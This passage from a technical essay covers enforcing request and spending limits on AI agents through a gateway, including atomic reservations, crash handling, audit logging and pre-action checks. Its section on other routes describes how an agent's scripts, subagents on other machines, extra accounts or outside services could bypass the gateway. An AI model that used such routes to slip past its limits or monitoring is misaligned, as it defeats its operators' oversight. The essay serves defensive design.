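A rate limit of two requests a minute, with a burst of 40, caps the agent at 1,000 requests over eight hours. Without the limit, a script could send 500 in ten seconds. When shutting the agent down, the operator also has to stop every background program it started, and work on other companies' computers may still continue. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which presents a framework for giving agents resource and time limits, notes that halting a model call midway would need support from the provider.

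A gateway can enforce the limit in whatever unit the operator has chosen, including the number of outside requests. It keeps the total within the limit only for traffic that passes through it, and only if it handles simultaneous requests correctly.

### Twenty workers and the last 20 requests

Suppose the agent has started 20 copies of a program, called workers, which share the limit of 1,000 requests. The counter stands at 980. All 20 workers read it at the same moment, and each finds that 20 requests remain and sends 20. The total is

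980 + 20 × 20 = 1,380.

Unlike the counter that lost updates in the earlier example, this one may work perfectly and can end the day at exactly 1,380. But reading "980" doesn't reserve the remaining 20 for a worker, so the other 19 workers can use them too.

The remedy is for the gateway to check the balance and claim part of it in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. Let L be the limit, U the amount already used and settled, and H the amount held in open reservations. When a worker asks for q requests, the gateway grants them only if

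U + H + q ≤ L,

and it adds q to H before it looks at any other worker's claim. When the worker finishes after using a of its q requests, the gateway subtracts q from H and adds a to U. Granting a reservation can't take U + H above L, and settling one can't raise U + H, because a is at most q. The true total is never more than U + H, so it never exceeds the limit.

The table follows the 20 workers through this process.

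| Event | Used | Held | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 workers are ready to start | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Worker 1 asks for 20 and gets them | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Workers 2 to 20 each ask for 20, and the gateway refuses | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Worker 1 finishes after sending 14 | 994 | 0 | 6 |
| Worker 7 asks for the remaining 6 and gets them | 994 | 6 | 0 |
| Worker 7 sends 2 requests and crashes | 994 | 6 | 0 |
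| The reservation expires, and the gateway's record shows 2 requests | 996 | 0 | 4 |

Khan tested the same fault on a small scale with real model calls. Three subagents shared a cap of $0.0006, and each made a call that cost $0.00023. Without a lock, all three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, and the total of $0.00069 exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of $0.00031 per call, every trial stayed within it.

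The safe version also made fewer calls. Two calls would have fitted under the cap, at a total of $0.00046, but two reservations came to $0.00062, so only one subagent could proceed. If the others had waited for the first to finish instead of giving up, one more could have proceeded. For the 20 workers, too, it is better to queue refused claims while reservations are still open.

### When a worker or the gateway crashes

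A crashed worker can't report what it used, and if the gateway never releases its reservation, a few crashes can tie up the whole allowance. But releasing a reservation too soon is also risky, because the worker may only be slow. If the gateway gave worker 7's six requests to worker 8 while worker 7 was waiting for a website, both workers could then send six requests.

To prevent this, every request should carry its reservation number, and the gateway should reject any request whose reservation has expired. The gateway can then safely release the unused part of an expired reservation, because a worker that resumes late can't use it. In the table, the gateway forwarded the requests itself, so it had a record that two were sent. Without that record, it would have to count all six as used, and the day's recorded total would be 1,000 when the actual total was 996.

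Zhang's Agent libOS handles crashes in a similar way:

1. It works out exactly which action the agent wants and whether the budget has room for it.
2. It saves the intended action and the reservation in a single database step, before contacting any outside service.
3. It checks the permissions again and carries out the action.
4. It records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.
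5. It replaces the reservation with the amount actually used.

If the system can establish that the action never started, it releases the reservation. A timeout or a crashed process isn't proof of that. If the action may have started and no better measurement exists, the system counts the full reservation as used and doesn't repeat the action automatically. This wastes some of the allowance, but it errs toward overcounting use rather than undercounting it. If three workers a day crash while holding 20 requests each, the agent loses at most 60 of its 1,000 requests. Smaller reservations reduce the loss but require more calls to the gateway.

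The gateway can also crash. If it restarted with its balance reset, it could grant another 1,000 requests, so it has to save each reservation to disk before letting the request through. Two copies of the gateway must either share a balance or each use a separate part of the allowance.

These limits hold only if no action uses more than its reservation. That is easy to ensure for single requests but harder for tokens. Khan warns that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on a reply's length doesn't cover. Retries cause a similar problem in Agent libOS, which reserves one unit for each model call and treats automatic retries as part of that call, so its total can differ from the number of requests sent. To enforce a request limit, the system has to make the reservation at a point that every retry passes through.

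### Refusing actions when the recorder is down

A gateway that stores the agent's remaining allowance on its own disk can enforce the limit while the detailed log is down. The overseer will then know that the agent sent at most 1,000 requests, but not where they went. In this case, the operator can choose whether to keep allowing requests. If the gateway can't save the allowance, it has to refuse all requests, because it no longer has a reliable count of what remains.

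If the gateway refuses every action until the log works again, which engineers call failing closed, no request can pass it without a record. But the agent then stops whenever the recorder fails. A recorder that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and this adds to the agent's own downtime. These outages are also likely to come at busy times, when buffers and disks fill up. Stopping can also do damage, for instance if an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one.

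There is little evidence yet on how well refusal works in practice. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, describes a suitable test, which would restart the gateway and interrupt the service that makes its decisions, then compare the calls that reached the other end with the log. The goal is a record of every call, and any gap would count as a defect, but only the plan has been published.

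Strict refusal also requires saving each record to lasting storage before the action, which takes longer than keeping it in memory. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports a median of 6.34 milliseconds for writing an audit record to a database, based on 20 measurements, and 39 to 56 microseconds for writing one to memory in a separate test setup. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gateway into an operating system, estimates that a lasting write would add about 1 millisecond to every decision, and its design omits the write for that reason. For an agent that sends 1,000 requests a day, 6.34 milliseconds per request adds up to only about six seconds, so the delay is a poor reason to skip the write. It is a better reason for a gateway that handles thousands of calls a second.

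A compromise is to let the agent continue on a small allowance while the recorder is down. The operator could reserve 20 of the 1,000 requests for outages, leaving 980 for normal use. During an outage, the gateway keeps a count of the reserved requests on its own disk and refuses further requests once all 20 are used. The total still can't exceed 1,000, and at most 20 requests have no detailed record. At the agent's average pace, 20 requests last about half an hour, though a busy script could use them in seconds.

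The allowance must be for the whole day. If it reset after every outage, ten short outages would permit 200 unrecorded requests and a total of 1,180. It should also cover only actions that are easy to undo or that finish something already under way. A purchase can usually wait until the recorder is working again.

### The 8.3-millisecond measurement

Nian and colleagues report in *Auditable Agents* that Aegis, which checks actions beforehand, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. This is the best-documented figure for the delay from such checks. Once the model has chosen a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

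Across the test's 1,000 consecutive calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so the median check adds less than 1 percent to a step. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about 12 held up or blocked by mistake, which would probably bother its users far more than the delay.

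The 8.3 milliseconds covers extracting the text, a round trip to the checking service, the risk scan and the rules. Aegis also produces a signed, hash-chained record of each call, but the list of timed steps doesn't include saving it. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that checking first is fast than that checking and durably saving the record are fast together. A budget reservation would also have to update a shared balance, and the test used 1,000 consecutive calls, so it doesn't show how long 20 simultaneous workers would wait. Even if the workers had to queue for the whole check, the last would wait about 20 × 8.3 = 166 milliseconds.

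Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built and that they haven't run a complete audit on a deployed system. Another design gives some reason to think the delay can be small. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. ATI's developers measured this on one laptop and didn't test heavy loads either.

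### Other routes and other accounts

The most serious objection to a gateway is that the agent's programs may be able to bypass it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that checks on tool calls may miss some of the ways tools run. Scripts that send their own requests are the obvious example.

An operator who can't rely on the log can enforce the limit closer to the network. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a running tool's network requests and system calls (its requests to the operating system). If it denies a request, the operation fails as though the tool lacked permission, and the agent may receive an explanation afterwards. An operator can also block all outgoing connections except those to the gateway, as Dai and colleagues did in their tests. A script's attempt to connect directly then fails, even if no one anticipated that script.

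This has to apply to every machine that runs the agent's work. In the Thursday example, a subagent on another machine sent 60 requests that never reached the gateway, and no reservation system would have stopped them. Outside services can also multiply what an agent does. If the agent sends one request to a service that downloads 500 pages for it, the gateway counts only one request against the agent's limit. To limit those downloads, the operator has to ask the service for a quota or block the service.

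Splitting work among accounts or subagents can defeat a limit, so every key and subagent should draw on one balance for the whole task or customer. Zhang's system charges each action to the process that took it and to every process above it, so starting more subagents doesn't increase the allowance. *Agent Contracts* has rules to keep the budgets an agent hands out within its own budget. Neither method covers an account that the operator hasn't connected to the system.

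A shared balance usually wastes less of the budget than fixed shares. One version of Khan's test split the $0.0006 cap equally among the three subagents. Each $0.0002 share was smaller than the reservation for a single call, so none of the subagents could make one. But a shared balance can be unfair. When four subagents drew on a 5-cent budget on a first-come, first-served basis, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If every subagent has essential work to do, the operator can guarantee each a minimum and share the rest.

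### Harm within the limit and useful work beyond it

Some of the most damaging actions use almost no resources. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway with rate limits for each agent, tool and session on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. One of its examples is a command that sets the number of running copies of a program to zero. The same command with a different number is routine maintenance, but with zero it takes the service offline in a single call, which even a limit of ten requests wouldn't prevent.

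The proposed gateway therefore also checks a command's arguments before allowing it. A quantity limit is still useful against runaway loops and repeated small harms, but an operator who wants to prevent a particular action has to forbid it or require approval.

Limits can also stop an agent before it has finished something useful. Wang and colleagues gave models six problems with one shared allowance, then compared the results with the best that seemed possible given the same models' performance on single problems. The models fell short of that best result in 71 of 72 comparisons. In the tighter setting, each model had a fifth of what it used without a limit. When it missed a problem that the best plan would have solved, it had usually used the allowance on other problems. This happened even though the agents with tools could see how much they had left.

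Cautious reservations add to the loss. Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 and refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents. Calls cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the software reserved about 1 cent for each, roughly 5.6 times the actual cost. The remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more calls but couldn't cover one reservation. Exact token counts would bring reservations close to the real cost, but obtaining them added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call in Khan's tests, so they are worth getting only near the limit.

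A limit does less damage if an agent that reaches it can still finish properly. When the allowance ran out in Wang and colleagues' tests, the harness blocked further counted commands but still let the model save its answers. The operator of an agent with 1,000 requests a day could likewise stop it from starting new tasks at 950 and keep the last 50 requests for finishing tasks already under way. A person could approve more requests for a task that warrants them, as long as the gateway records the new limit before the agent uses it.
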